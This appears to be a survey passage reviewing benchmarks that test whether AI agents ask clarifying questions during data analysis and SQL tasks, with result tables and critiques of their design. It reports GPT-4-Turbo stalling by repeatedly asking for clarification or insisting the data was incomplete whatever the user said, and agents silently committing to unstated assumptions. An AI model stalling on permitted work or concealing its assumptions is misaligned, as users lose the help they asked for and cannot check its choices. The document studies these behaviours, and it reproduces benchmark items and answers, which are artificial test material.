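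The discarded tasks also show that low scores on BIRD-Interact reflect difficult queries as well as poor clarifying questions. A much newer model than GPT-5 failed more than 60 percent of the main set even when given the important clarifications. Some of these failures may have occurred because Li and colleagues left the technical details out of the clarifications.

They left those details out because the scoring often ignores them. For analysis questions, BIRD-Interact's default check strips rounding and the removal of duplicates from both queries before comparing the results. A model therefore isn't penalized for never asking about decimals, although under the annotators' rules every ambiguity should require clarification. Other ambiguities don't always require it either. On the 171 tasks, the model answered correctly 22.8 percent of the time without asking anything.

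When the agent could ask questions, its accuracy rose to 74.3 percent. But for more than half of its correct answers, there was at least one listed ambiguity it had never asked about. It may have guessed the reading the annotators intended, or the ambiguity may not have affected the result. Such a guess would fail with a user who meant something else, and it cannot be detected from a score based on the final answer.

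Accuracy rose from 64.9 percent when the agent was instructed to ask two questions to 88.9 percent when it was instructed to ask ten. With ten, an average of 4.8 questions per task matched a listed ambiguity, 2.9 concerned other details the user could supply, and 1.8 had no answer.

Li and colleagues then told the agent to write a ranked list of questions before asking any. It planned 4.1 questions per task in the smaller set but asked only 3.3. After a few replies, it often became confident and wrote the query without returning to the rest of its list. Their remedy, PlanPool, stores the list outside the conversation and blocks the final query until the agent has asked or deliberately dropped every question. The agent can also add questions.

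| Tasks | Method | Correct answers | Listed ambiguities asked about | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set (171) | Agent decides freely | 74.3% | 73.9% | 2.3 |
| Smaller set (171) | Written plan | 79.5% | 80.8% | 3.3 |
| Smaller set (171) | PlanPool | 81.3% | 87.5% | 4.2 |
| Main set (225) | Agent decides freely | 67.1% | 68.6% | 2.0 |
| Main set (225) | Written plan | 69.8% | 78.8% | 2.9 |
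| Main set (225) | PlanPool | 67.1% | 84.6% | 3.6 |

On the main set, PlanPool asked about many more of the listed ambiguities than the unguided agent did but was no more accurate. On the smaller set, simply instructing the agent to ask ten questions beat PlanPool by nearly eight points. Li and colleagues call the questions about unlisted details "non-critical", but some may have helped, which would mean the annotators' lists left out things the agent needed to know. Repeated questions are another possible explanation, since the agent asked 4.8 matching questions about an average of 3.6 ambiguities.

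Every task in these experiments is ambiguous, so they do not measure over-asking.

### Ambig-DS: a working model of the wrong thing

In predictive data science, an agent can build a model that runs without errors but predicts the wrong quantity. *Ambig-DS*, by researchers at Novo Nordisk, tests for this with tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. Each task has a complete version and an ambiguous one, and both use the original contest's scoring.

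In 51 tasks, the agent cannot tell which column to predict. In one contest, the goal is to predict the number of bikes rented each hour, which is in a column called "count". The ambiguous version renames this column "val_1", adds a decoy called "val_2", gives most of the other columns meaningless names, and describes the target as a "value". The decoy contains the same values as the real column in a different order, and the builders adjusted it so that both would be about equally easy to predict. They tried six ways of guessing the real column, three of which used leading language models. The guesses were right 49 to 63 percent of the time, and no method was reliably better than chance.

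In the other 61 tasks, the agent knows what to predict but not how the contest will score its predictions. In one contest, the agent predicts which aerial photographs contain a cactus, and its score depends on how well its probabilities rank photographs with a cactus above those without. The ambiguous version mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure". An agent that submits yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities loses most of the ranking information.

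The next table covers the 51 tasks with an unclear target. Scores run from 0 to 1. In the columns marked "can ask", the agent could look at the data and then send one question of at most 50 words to a language model that had the answer.

| Model | Complete task | Ambiguous | Ambiguous, can ask | Wrong target | Wrong target, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% | 4% |
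| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% | 18% |

An agent that chose between the two columns at random would be wrong half the time, so the error rates follow largely from the design and are less informative than what the agents told the user. In 64 percent of runs, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the ambiguity while working, but it never invited the user to correct its choice. Only GPT-5.4 did, in 4 percent of runs.

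Many of the agents stated their choice, although *Ambig-DS* describes all of this as silent commitment. Gemini 3 Flash named the target it had picked in 75 percent of its final summaries and GPT-5.4 in about 70 percent, but Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 12 percent. A user who reads a summary that names the target can at least see which column the agent used. Silent assumptions were far more common when the scoring was unclear. In that case, GPT-5.4 mentioned its choice in 18 percent of summaries and the other four models never did.

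Unclear scoring also lowered average scores less, by 0.04 to 0.09. Agents optimised for the wrong measure in 5 to 18 percent of runs. In another 8 to 49 percent, they made a near-empty submission, such as the same prediction for every row. *Ambig-DS* counts these submissions as a response to the ambiguity. That seems doubtful for two models, because letting them ask questions barely changed the rate for GPT-5.4 Nano (49 to 46 percent) and did not change it for Gemini 3.1 Pro (33 percent).

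The researchers also compared two prompts. The permissive one told the agent it could ask one question. The conservative one added that the agent should ask only if it could not solve the task from the instructions and data, and that unnecessary questions carried a penalty. The table shows how often each model asked.

| What is unclear | Model | Permissive: ambiguous tasks | Permissive: complete tasks | Conservative: ambiguous tasks | Conservative: complete tasks |
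|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 51% | 94% | 0% |
| Target | Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 88% | 96% | 2% |
| Target | GPT-5.4 | 94% | 65% | 33% | 4% |
| Target | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 2% |
| Target | GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% | 98% | 51% | 8% |
| Scoring | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 33% | 70% | 0% |
| Scoring | Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 95% | 16% | 5% |
| Scoring | GPT-5.4 | 100% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
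| Scoring | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Scoring | GPT-5.4 Nano | 79% | 87% | 0% | 5% |

With the permissive prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved exactly like the model that always asks. On complete tasks with a stated target, 88 percent of its questions were about style. Gemini 3 Flash mostly asked for things that went beyond clarification, such as advice on how to build the model.

With the conservative prompt, models that failed to get the missing information had usually not asked at all. No model asked about the wrong topic in more than 8 percent of runs, whereas GPT-5.4 went ahead without asking in 67 percent of the tasks with an unclear target and in all of those with unclear scoring. The prompt's wording may partly explain the result for unclear scoring. An agent can complete a task without knowing how the contest scores it, so one told to ask only when it cannot solve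 the task might reasonably not ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro nevertheless asked in 70 percent of these tasks and never asked about a fully specified one, so the instruction left room for useful questions.

### CLARITY: users who answer badly

The simulated users in BIRD-Interact and *Ambig-DS* give a usable answer to any reasonable question within their scope. *CLARITY* (Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the software company Oracle, includes users who fail to give usable answers to such questions. Its system takes a clear question with a known SQL query and replaces up to two column names or values with words that fit several entries, or none. It then writes a conversation in which the agent asks what the user meant.

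In one insurance question, the user asks for the "date claim" where the "amount" is no more than average. The agent asks whether the date is when the customer made the claim or when the company settled it, and whether the amount is the one claimed or the one settled. The user replies only "made and settled", and the model must work out which word answers which question. Other users give a clear short answer, a longer explanation, or "I don't know".

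On questions adapted from Spider, an older text-to-SQL benchmark, GPT-5 wrote a correct query or correctly declined in 79 percent of conversations where the user gave long answers, 77 percent with partial answers, 70 percent with unhelpful ones and 63 percent with short ones. The scores for unhelpful and short answers don't show which kind of user is easier to work with, because the tasks differ. In Sarwar and colleagues' example of an unhelpful reply, the correct response is to write no query. That standard is debatable, since a good assistant might show the results for both columns or suggest the likelier one.

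Because *CLARITY* supplies the whole conversation in advance, the tested model never decides whether to ask. A separate test used AmbiSQL, an existing tool that looks for ambiguities in database questions. It flagged 98.9 to 100 percent of the questions with ambiguous columns, but the reported figures include no clear questions for comparison. It identified the right term and columns less often, in 58 percent of Spider questions with one ambiguous column and 20 percent of those with two. On BIRD, the figures were 50 and 5 percent. The results for two ambiguities rest on few examples, because only about 200 of the benchmark's nearly 9,900 single questions contain two.

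Some of the questions are also unlike anything a person would ask. In one, the user asks for the number of addresses in the state "U.S. states" and then explains that they meant Colorado. Three database experts checked whether each of 448 sampled items met the definition of its category, but not whether anyone would write it.

### What stays fixed

These tests include several parts of data work that a benchmark like CLAMBER leaves out. The model must inspect tables and documentation before it can ask a sensible question, one answer may lead to another question, and a wrong assumption can affect a whole analysis without causing an error. But each test starts from a solved task, and the solution limits what can be unclear.

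One limit of these tests is how they handle messy data. Saparina and Lapata exclude problems such as missing values from their definition of ambiguity. *Ambig-DS* bases its unclear-target tasks only on contests with a single clean target column. BIRD-Interact's databases are closer to ordinary data, with empty fields, inconsistent column names and numbers mixed with units, but the correct query already determines how to treat them. An analyst who found that half the ages were missing might ask whether the comparison was still worth making, but none of these tests would give credit for that question.

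BIRD-Interact shares HiL-Bench's limitation of accepting only one exact answer. If the reference query defines "elderly" as over 80, an assistant that reports results for cutoffs of 65, 70 and 80 fails.

A version of the museum task in Li and colleagues' study shows how far a test can depend on its reference query. The agent asks how to calculate the museum's conservation priority, and the simulated user supplies the formula:

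priority = (historical significance + research value + cultural score) × (10 − condition) / 30

Condition is scored from 1 (excellent) to 10 (critical). An artefact whose three ratings add up to 24 has a priority of 24 × 9 / 30 = 7.2 if its condition is excellent and 0 if it is critical. The user asked which artefacts need urgent care, but the finished list puts those in critical condition at the bottom. The agent asked five questions, none of them about this contradiction, and the benchmark marked the query correct.

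The simulated user could give that formula because it had access to the reference query. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that real users may start with only a vague goal and no answer in mind. They say they gave the simulated user the query to make the evaluation more reliable. Annotators also wrote the follow-up requests, so the user in BIRD-Interact never changes direction in response to a surprising first result.

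## ConDABench: tasks rebuilt from published analyses

BIRD-Interact's annotators started with clear requests and made them ambiguous. Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft built the ConDABench benchmark from published data analyses, working backwards from each finding to a question and a program that reproduces the result.

ConDABench names three situations in which an assistant needs to talk to its user: when the data is unclean, when the task is ambiguous, and when someone has to explore the data before the scope of the task is clear. It says that earlier attempts to create such tasks by injecting ambiguity, such as CLAMBER and Kim and colleagues' test sets, "do not cover the complexity and the gamut of tasks requiring interaction".

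The objection is about coverage. Dutta and colleagues do not argue that injected gaps look unnatural or are easy to spot. They state the objection in one sentence and do not measure it. They did not run the same models on both kinds of test, or count how often real analyses lead to each of the three situations. Their comparison table covers three other benchmarks about tables and data analysis but omits the two they criticise. Those two are easy to criticise on this point because they consist mostly of short questions without data files. The objection applies less clearly to BIRD-Interact, which appeared in the same year and has messy databases and tasks that take several questions to settle.

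### From a finding to a task

A ConDABench task consists of a question, an answer, the data files, and a program that computes the answer from the data. Articles rarely include the program or explain every choice behind a result, so language models have to reconstruct what is missing. Dutta and colleagues illustrate the process with a modified version of one of their tasks.

1. **Question and answer.** A language model reads an article and turns its findings into questions. Suppose the article reports that the ratings of low-budget horror films have almost nothing to do with their budgets, with a correlation of −0.1259. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The model writes a question about this relationship and records the finding as the answer. A second model checks that the article supports the answer.
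2. **Program.** Another model, the code generator, receives the question and the data but not the answer, and writes a program. A reviewer model that knows the answer checks the program's output. In the example, the generator deals with missing values but picks the wrong cut-off for "low-budget". The reviewer replies that the correlation is higher than expected and suggests varying the cut-off. With a cut-off of $1,000,000, the program produces −0.1259.
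3. **Filter.** If no program reproduces the answer within a fixed number of rounds, the researchers discard the question.
4. **Conversation.** The tested assistant receives the question and the data. A simulated user has both of these and the program. If the assistant asks what "low-budget" means, the simulated user checks the program and replies that it means under $1,000,000. If the assistant asks whether to ignore missing values or estimate them, the reply also comes from the program.

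Basing the simulated user's replies on the program keeps them consistent with the expected answer. Without the program, the simulated user would have to make up a cut-off. If it said five million dollars, an assistant that asked the right question and did the analysis correctly would get a different correlation and fail the task.

The program also lets the simulated user answer questions that nobody anticipated. Unlike the simulated user in HiL-Bench, this one can explain any choice in the program, including how to clean the data. But ConDABench has no list of gaps to show which questions a task needs, so it can't measure precision or recall, and it doesn't separate ambiguous tasks from clear ones.

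### Guarding against leaks

The reviewer and the simulated user both have information that another model is supposed to work out. Suppose the question asks for the average age in the department with the most faculty, which is history, where the average is 49. If the generator wrongly picks psychology, a careless reviewer might reveal that history is the largest department. The generator could then hard-code "history" without counting the faculty. The program would print the right answer, but it wouldn't help a simulated user that had to explain how to find the largest department.

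To prevent this, the reviewer compares the output with the answer, drafts feedback about any mismatch, and checks the draft for leaks and usefulness before sending it.

The simulated user never sees the answer, but it could mention the $1,000,000 cut-off before the assistant asks. The test would then not show whether the assistant would have noticed that the cut-off was missing. To prevent this, the simulated user first classifies each message from the assistant as an answer, a clarification or a confirmation, and gives details only when the assistant needs them. A final answer ends the conversation even if it is wrong, so an assistant that assumes a different cut-off without asking gets no correction.

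An appendix describes a more generous simulated user. In a betting example, this user tells the assistant to start with $1,000 if the assistant asks about the starting amount or "makes its own assumption". The two descriptions are compatible if the user corrects only assumptions that the assistant states before its final answer. An assistant that outlines its plan first would then have its wrong guesses corrected without asking anything, but one that states the same guesses with its answer would fail.

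In *Open Tabular Insight Extraction*, a survey of systems and benchmarks for analysing tables, Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos (2026) warn that giving a simulated user like this one the code and telling it not to share it risks leaking information that the assistant never requested. Their warning also covers BIRD-Interact. Dutta and colleagues do not report how often their own guards fail.

### Which tasks survived

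The researchers began with 338 articles: 283 from TidyTuesday (a weekly community project for analysing public datasets), 30 Kaggle notebooks, and 25 scientific papers. The articles yielded 2,398 candidate questions, and the generator reproduced the answers to 1,420 of them (59.2 percent). About half of these require a definite answer, about half are open-ended, and 11 require a forecast.

In most of the failed cases, either the article's statement did not follow from the data files or someone had updated the files after publication. Dropping these questions makes sense, since no assistant could answer them as the article did. But the filter also removes sound findings when the generator could not reconstruct the unstated choices behind them. The more unstated choices an analysis has, the harder it is to reconstruct, and the more an assistant would need to ask. The filter may therefore remove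 some of the tasks that would best support the objection.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *PrepBench* with a set of data-preparation exercises. Their automated process reproduced the known results for 57.3 percent of the tasks, almost the same rate as ConDABench's, but they kept the remaining tasks and finished the code for them by hand.

Human experts checked 275 ConDABench tasks and found that 20 (7.27 percent) needed correction. Dutta and colleagues compare this with error rates of 4 to 10 percent in established datasets.

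ConDABench calls a task "deep" if the generator and reviewer needed three or more rounds to reach the answer, and "shallow" otherwise. Only 103 tasks are deep. In the other 1,317 (93 percent), the generator reached the article's answer on its first or second attempt, with at most one round of feedback, so a model could solve most of these tasks with little help. The paper treats the number of rounds as a sign of how many choices the analysis involved, although programming mistakes could also add rounds.

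Some questions in *ConDABench* leave little to clarify. One example in the version published at a database conference (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is "Which month has the highest number of visitors on this site?" The answer is May, with 3,364 visitors. It may be unclear whether the site counts visits or separate people, but an assistant can probably find out from the data.

### The recovered choices may not be the author's

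A program that reproduces a published result shows one way to reach it, but the author may have used another. In the film example, an exact match to −0.1259 is fairly strong evidence for the cut-off, because most other cut-offs would give a different number. But the generator can also vary other choices, such as how to treat missing values. The more combinations it tries, the more likely a wrong one is to match by chance.

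It is even harder to infer the author's method from a verbal answer. Many programs would support the finding that returning visitors spend longer on a website than new ones. This may be why 62 percent of TidyTuesday's open-ended questions passed the filter, compared with 55 percent of those with a definite answer.

A wrong reconstruction often doesn't affect the score. If every reasonable way of cleaning the data gives May as the busiest month, the simulated user can safely describe the wrong cleaning step, though the task also doesn't require a question about cleaning. The error matters when the answer depends on a choice and the generator finds a wrong choice that happens to fit the published answer.

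In an extreme example from Dutta and colleagues, an article says that Afghanistan had the highest death rate from indoor air pollution in 1990, with 370.05 deaths per 100,000 people, but in the data the Solomon Islands had the highest rate. The generator's program deletes the Solomon Islands and then reports Afghanistan. An assistant that reads the data correctly will fail this task, and asking won't help, because nobody would think to ask whether to leave out the Solomon Islands. In another case, an article describes investment figures for several years as missing although the file contains them, and the program also treats them as missing.

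The researchers found only a small fraction of incorrect tasks and traced most of them to errors in the articles. They give one error rate for the whole sample, but errors could be more common among the deep tasks because a generator that goes through many rounds has more chances to fit a faulty answer.

Even an accurately reconstructed task has only one accepted answer. One open-ended question is how the behaviour of new and returning visitors differs and how this affects revenue. The expected answer gives revenue of 1,470 for returning visitors and 422 for new ones. These look like totals, which depend on how many visitors of each kind there were. Revenue per visitor is arguably the better way to compare the two groups, but an assistant that reported it could reach the opposite conclusion, and the judge would probably mark it wrong.

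### Results for models up to 2025

The results cover only earlier models, the newest being GPT-5-chat from August 2025. The 2026 version of the paper reports the same scores. Gomm and colleagues, writing in September 2026, discuss ConDABench's design but give no scores for newer models.

GPT-4o, an older model, played the user and judged the answers. The researchers ran the tested models in up to three set-ups. The next table includes two of them: a simple tool that runs the model's code, and OpenAI's Assistants API, which writes, runs and revises code over several steps. The clarification rating is a judge model's score for how far the assistant sought clarification, from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

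| Model | Set-up | Correct: all tasks | Correct: deep tasks | Good conversations | Clarification rating | Average exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Code tool | 81.1% | 54.4% | 92.5% | 3.3 | 1.08 |
| o4-mini | Code tool | 72.5% | 42.7% | 92.9% | 3.3 | 1.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | Code tool | 70.2% | 46.6% | 90.3% | 7.1 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | Code tool | 71.4% | 46.6% | 91.6% | 8.1 | 1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | Assistants API | 69.0% | 43.7% | 38.2% | 56.6 | 2.32 |
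| GPT-4.1-mini | Code tool | 63.9% | 34.0% | 87.6% | 12.0 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Assistants API | 71.7% | 47.6% | 34.7% | 59.7 | 2.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Code tool | 47.7% | 22.6% | 40.8% | 69.3 | 3.06 |

OpenAI's o3 did best, 8.6 points ahead of o4-mini, but it solved only 54.37 percent of the deep tasks. Newer models generally got more answers right in shorter conversations. Dutta and colleagues conclude that developers are making models that "do more with less interaction" but are not necessarily better at long collaborations.

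The scores depend on which models play the user and the judge. GPT-4o scored 59.0 percent as the assistant when GPT-4o also played both of those roles. Replacing only the judge with Qwen3-32B raised the score to 66.4 percent, and replacing only the user raised it to 63.1 percent. The GPT-4o judge agreed with human annotators on 88 percent of answers and the Qwen judge on 82 percent. All the models in the table were tested with the same user and judge, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the absolute scores.

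The conversation-quality score is harder to interpret. A statistical model combines six ratings to label each conversation good or bad. Three ratings cover good behaviour (seeking clarification, explaining the steps, and offering an insight), and three cover bad behaviour (repeating messages, disobeying an instruction or doing something unintended, and doing unnecessary work). The researchers fitted the model to 80 conversations that experts had labelled, 39 good and 41 bad, and it reached an F1 of 0.75. Labelling every conversation good would give an F1 of about 0.66 on the same mix.

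The rubric treats seeking clarification as good behaviour, but the models that asked most had some of the lowest quality scores. GPT-4.1 had good conversations 92 percent of the time with the code tool and 38 percent with the Assistants API. Dutta and colleagues attribute the difference to the API's wordy explanations and repetition of internal steps to the user. But their ratings show almost no repetition in either set-up and only slightly more unnecessary work with the API. The large differences are that GPT-4.1 sought clarification and explained its steps far more often with the API, and the rubric lists both as good.

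The statistical model therefore seems to have learned to score conversations lower for at least one of these behaviours. The experts had labelled conversations by two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and may have disliked the questions those models asked. A high quality score on ConDABench doesn't show that a model asks good clarifying questions, because models that hardly ask any often get high scores.

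### Did the tasks need clarifying questions?

The conversation lengths show how much o3 managed alone. Every conversation has at least one exchange, and o3 averaged 1.06 on the tasks it solved. At most about 6 percent of those conversations can therefore have gone beyond its first reply. So the share of all tasks that o3 solved without learning anything from the user was at least

0.94 × 81.06% = 76%

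On the deep tasks, the average for correct answers was 1.16, and the same calculation gives at least 45 percent.

One explanation is that o3 was good at inferring what the question meant. Dutta and colleagues describe a medical question in which OpenAI's reasoning models connected "complex medicines" with orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, while Gemini pointed out that context was missing. They count this as a strength of the reasoning models. Asking would have been unnecessary if a user would have intended that link. But if the phrase could mean several things, the models made an assumption that happened to match the article, and the score would be the same in either case.

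The other explanation is that most tasks did not need a clarifying question. The large share of shallow tasks supports this, since the code generator also solved them with little or no feedback. Gaps like the one in the film example, where the result changes with an unstated cut-off, may be uncommon in the benchmark. Dutta and colleagues do not say how many tasks have one.

Comparing set-ups doesn't isolate the effect of asking, because the Assistants API revises its code as well as asking more. Both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini asked far more with the API than with the code tool, but GPT-4.1 scored about two points lower and GPT-4.1-mini about eight points higher. Long conversations can also be a sign of failure. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 7.2 exchanges with the code tool and solved 33 percent of the tasks, because it kept requesting clarification or insisting that the data was incomplete, whatever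 the user replied.

Some of the harder tasks do seem to have depended on information the models lacked. GPT-4o failed more often on tasks that involved machine learning, and the researchers suspect that it should have asked about choices such as how to split the data for training and testing. More reasoning did not help o4-mini on the deep tasks. It solved 45.5 percent at the lowest reasoning setting and 42.7 percent at both higher ones. This could be because the tasks depended on choices that reasoning could not reveal, or because some of the expected answers were wrong. The difference is only about three tasks.

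ConDABench reports only how models score when they can ask questions. A more direct test would also run each model on the same tasks without the option to ask, and again with a complete request. If a model scored about as well without asking as with a complete request, the tasks would not require clarifying questions.

### A similar test with all three conditions

Xu and colleagues ran all three conditions on PrepBench. They took 306 tasks from Preppin' Data, which publishes weekly exercises for users of Tableau Prep, a commercial tool for cleaning and reshaping tables. People wrote the requests, and the researchers injected no ambiguity into the originals. The gaps are therefore more natural than those in most tests, although the writers were setting exercises and didn't need the results themselves.

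Each exercise comes with its correct output tables. The researchers reconstructed code that produces these tables, then used it to find gaps in the request. For example, a request might call for removing duplicate records for the same attendee without specifying which record to keep. Nearly half of the gaps concerned how an operation should handle such cases. The simulated user has a list of the gaps and their answers, and consults the code when a reasonable question is not on the list.

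The next table shows how often four of the ten tested models produced the correct tables. The first column of results comes from subtracting the reported gains from the other scores.

| Model | Original request, can't ask | Original request, can ask | Rewritten, complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | about 30% | 54.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 25% | 53.3% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 24% | 52.0% | 70.3% |
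| GPT-4o | about 13% | 16.7% | 39.5% |

Across all ten models, a complete request raised success by 27 to 56 points, while the option to ask raised it by 4 to 28 points. Most of these tasks therefore needed more information than the request contained, and the models obtained only part of it by asking. GPT-5.1-Codex recovered less than half of the success it lost to unclear requests by asking.

Asking more questions did not reliably improve results. Each model could ask up to two and a half times as many questions as a task had gaps. DevStral 2 used over 95 percent of its allowance and gained 20 points, while GPT-5.1-Codex used about 60 percent and gained 25. Models were worst at noticing when a request did not specify which columns should link two tables, because they often assumed the user intended the columns they had chosen.

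The gain from complete requests probably overstates how much unclear requests would hurt a real user. GPT-5.1 rewrote the requests with the finished code as a reference, so the new versions may contain hints about how to do the task as well as what the user wants. GPT-5.1-Codex then tested whether the rewritten requests were clear enough, which may have favoured that model over the others. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models related to those used to build the benchmark could have an advantage. The scoring also requires all the output tables to match, so an assistant can fail over a detail that a user would hardly notice or could easily correct.

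Even so, PrepBench shows that tasks rebuilt from existing work can depend heavily on clarification without any injected ambiguity. Its tasks are also longer than ConDABench's, with nearly half requiring more than 100 lines of code, whereas ConDABench's programs average 24 lines. Longer analyses usually involve more choices, so PrepBench's results may not apply to ConDABench.

### How much of the objection ConDABench answers

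Dutta and colleagues say earlier tests fail to cover three situations. Of the three, ConDABench best represents unclean data. Gomm and colleagues list it among the few benchmarks that deliberately keep messy tables. Its simulated user can answer questions about how to clean them, so an assistant that asks about missing values can get a useful reply, which most tests with injected ambiguity don't offer.

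ConDABench's ambiguous questions are harder to classify as injected or natural. Nobody deliberately deleted the cut-off for "low-budget" from the film question, so the gap isn't injected. But no person asked the question either, because a language model wrote it from a finding that an author had reported. The article might define "low-budget" a few paragraphs earlier, in which case the gap would come from taking the finding out of its context.

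ConDABench mostly leaves out the third situation, exploration. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that it has no users who change their minds mid-conversation and no requests such as "Give me some insights about this data". Its open-ended questions allow for some exploration, but each has an expected answer taken from an article. The article's author has usually finished exploring and left out the questions that led nowhere. An assistant helping someone start an analysis would have to deal with those questions too.

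## What real analysis questions leave open

A request for the average summer temperature in Copenhagen doesn't specify which years to include, which months count as summer, or whether "average" means the mean or the median, but most people would still consider it reasonable. Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) use this example in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* to argue that incomplete requests are a normal part of working with an assistant. Their framework helps separate the gaps that call for a clarifying question from those an assistant should fill. ConDABench's rebuilt tasks do not record this distinction.

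### Why people leave things out

Gomm and colleagues start from an ideal they call the "platonic query". It specifies the exact data needed and every detail of the method, so it has only one interpretation. To write one about Copenhagen, a user would have to know which temperature records exist and which statistical choices the calculation involves, and few users know this much before they start.

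Users also leave out what they expect a system to infer, as people do in ordinary conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that cooperative speakers give enough information for their purpose and no more. Some gaps have a conventional answer, such as "the highest mountain," which means the highest in the world. Other gaps leave a choice among well-defined options. For instance, a request for the "relationship between" two columns allows a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the values follow a straight line, or a Spearman correlation, which compares their rankings.

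"What is the average temperature?" is different because no convention supplies the place, and there are too many possible places to choose from. Gomm and colleagues call such a request "uncooperative" because it doesn't give the system enough information to find even one valid interpretation. The user may simply be mistaken about what the system knows. A "cooperative" request leads to at least one valid interpretation, and an unambiguous request leads to exactly one without requiring the system to choose.

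Gomm and colleagues object that most research treats ambiguity as a defect and tries to uncover "a single, latent user intent". A user who has never heard of Pearson or Spearman correlation has no hidden preference between them. An assistant can pick either and say which it used, but a benchmark that stores only the Pearson result will mark the Spearman result wrong. The objection applies to BIRD-Interact, which pairs each ambiguity with one SQL fragment. It applies less well to AMBROSIA, which Gomm and colleagues cite as an example, because AMBROSIA requires a query for each interpretation.

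The framework assumes that users leave gaps on purpose, but Gomm and colleagues offer no evidence from users for this. Some of the gaps in the questions that Wen and colleagues collected were probably oversights. The wording of a request rarely shows whether a gap is deliberate. Gomm and colleagues recommend that systems disclose their choices, which would help in either case.

The data also affect how safe a choice is. The mean and median of Copenhagen's summer temperatures are probably close, but a country's mean and median incomes can differ by a lot.

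### Fifteen benchmarks under the same criteria

Gomm and colleagues applied their framework to 15 datasets: ten for answering questions about tables, two for text-to-SQL and three for data analysis. They sampled 500 questions from each, except for two datasets that contain fewer. GPT-5 judged every question by five criteria.

| Criterion | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "GDP of Brazil" | "The company's revenue" |
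| Time | States a period, needs none, or clearly means the latest data | "What was the stock price of Apple?" |
| Place or setting | "Companies in Japan", or a natural worldwide scope | "Highest-paid employees", with no company |
| Goal | Names an operation, such as counting or ranking | "Tell me about" |
| Method | Gives the measure, or has a standard default | "Best", with no measure |

A question counted as unambiguous only if it passed all five. Few questions in any of the datasets did, and the share was particularly low in DA-Eval and DA-Code, two benchmarks of complex analysis. Yet most of the datasets accept only one answer. A model that fails may therefore have miscalculated or chosen a different reasonable interpretation, and the score doesn't show which.

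In a second check, GPT-5 mini looked for questions that relied on details a user would not know without seeing the table, such as column names or internal order numbers. Such questions were common in many datasets, especially those for complex analysis. Their writers were apparently looking at the table when they wrote them, which makes the right data easier to find than it would be for a real user's question.

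The audit probably overstates how often an assistant needs to ask about a file the user has uploaded. Gomm and colleagues designed the criteria for systems that must first find the right table in a huge collection. GPT-5 was instructed to imagine a researcher who had every table in the world and no chance to ask questions. A question that gave its time period as "in the dataset" therefore failed, although the phrase is clear when the user has supplied the dataset. Gomm and colleagues also report that many of the ambiguous questions specified the procedure and were unclear only about the data. An uploaded file would supply much of that missing information.

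To check the labels, a data-science expert reviewed 148 of the questions and agreed with GPT-5's overall verdict on 95 percent. The expert saw GPT-5's labels first, which tends to raise agreement. Annotators in early trials had often disagreed simply because they knew different things, so Gomm and colleagues rejected independent labelling. Whether a convention settles a gap thus depends partly on who reads the question.

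### Tapilot-Crossing: a simulated company

The audit covers single questions, but an analysis usually takes a series of them. *Tapilot-Crossing* (Li, Huo and colleagues, 2024) produced such series by having four GPT-4 agents play an administrator, a client, a data scientist and a chatbot. The agents worked with five Kaggle tables, on tennis, credit cards, fast food, laptop prices and Melbourne housing.

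The administrator invented clients with jobs and backgrounds and interviewed them about their goals. The data scientist worked with each client to turn a goal into specific questions, which the chatbot answered in code. Two doctoral students chose the scenarios and corrected errors throughout. They could use only 23.5 percent of the chatbot's code without changes. The project produced 1,024 interactions within a month for $66.70.

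The planning stage settles many details before the test begins. In one example, a client interested in tennis adds the condition "grass" because his invented biography places him in London. Each question also has an expected type of result, such as a list or a plot, partly to make it less ambiguous.

About half of the interactions (534) call for one of six responses:

- correcting or refining earlier code
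- telling the user that the data cannot answer the request, or that the request contains a factual error
- asking a clarifying question
- making a reasonable assumption instead of asking
- answering a question about a plot
- drawing a conclusion from the results

The other 490 are clear coding tasks, some of which use a private code library that the model has not seen before.

Li, Huo and colleagues included interactions that call for an assumption because frequent questions can make users impatient and conversations long. Gomm and colleagues argue similarly for letting the system choose. But the benchmark sorts the interactions in advance by the response they need, scores each type separately, and uses GPT-4 Turbo to simulate the user in the clarification items. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can tell when to ask and when to assume.

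The best of the four models, a version of GPT-4, scored 20.9 percent with a basic prompt and 25.9 percent with tools and step-by-step reasoning. Its score rose to 30.2 percent when it also received its recent history and an outline of the logic behind the previous answer. But this addition made it worse at making reasonable assumptions. If the previous exchange contained no assumption, the model tended to choose "none of the above" instead of making one. All four models date from 2023, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

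Dutta and colleagues criticise the benchmark for its fixed set of scenarios. *ADA Benchmark Evaluation* (2025), another version of their paper, also lists the benchmark as having no conversational evaluation. That is too harsh, since models can question a simulated user on some items. However, the test does assume that the conversation so far contains no errors. Li, Huo and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations are messier and that one question may need several rounds of clarification.

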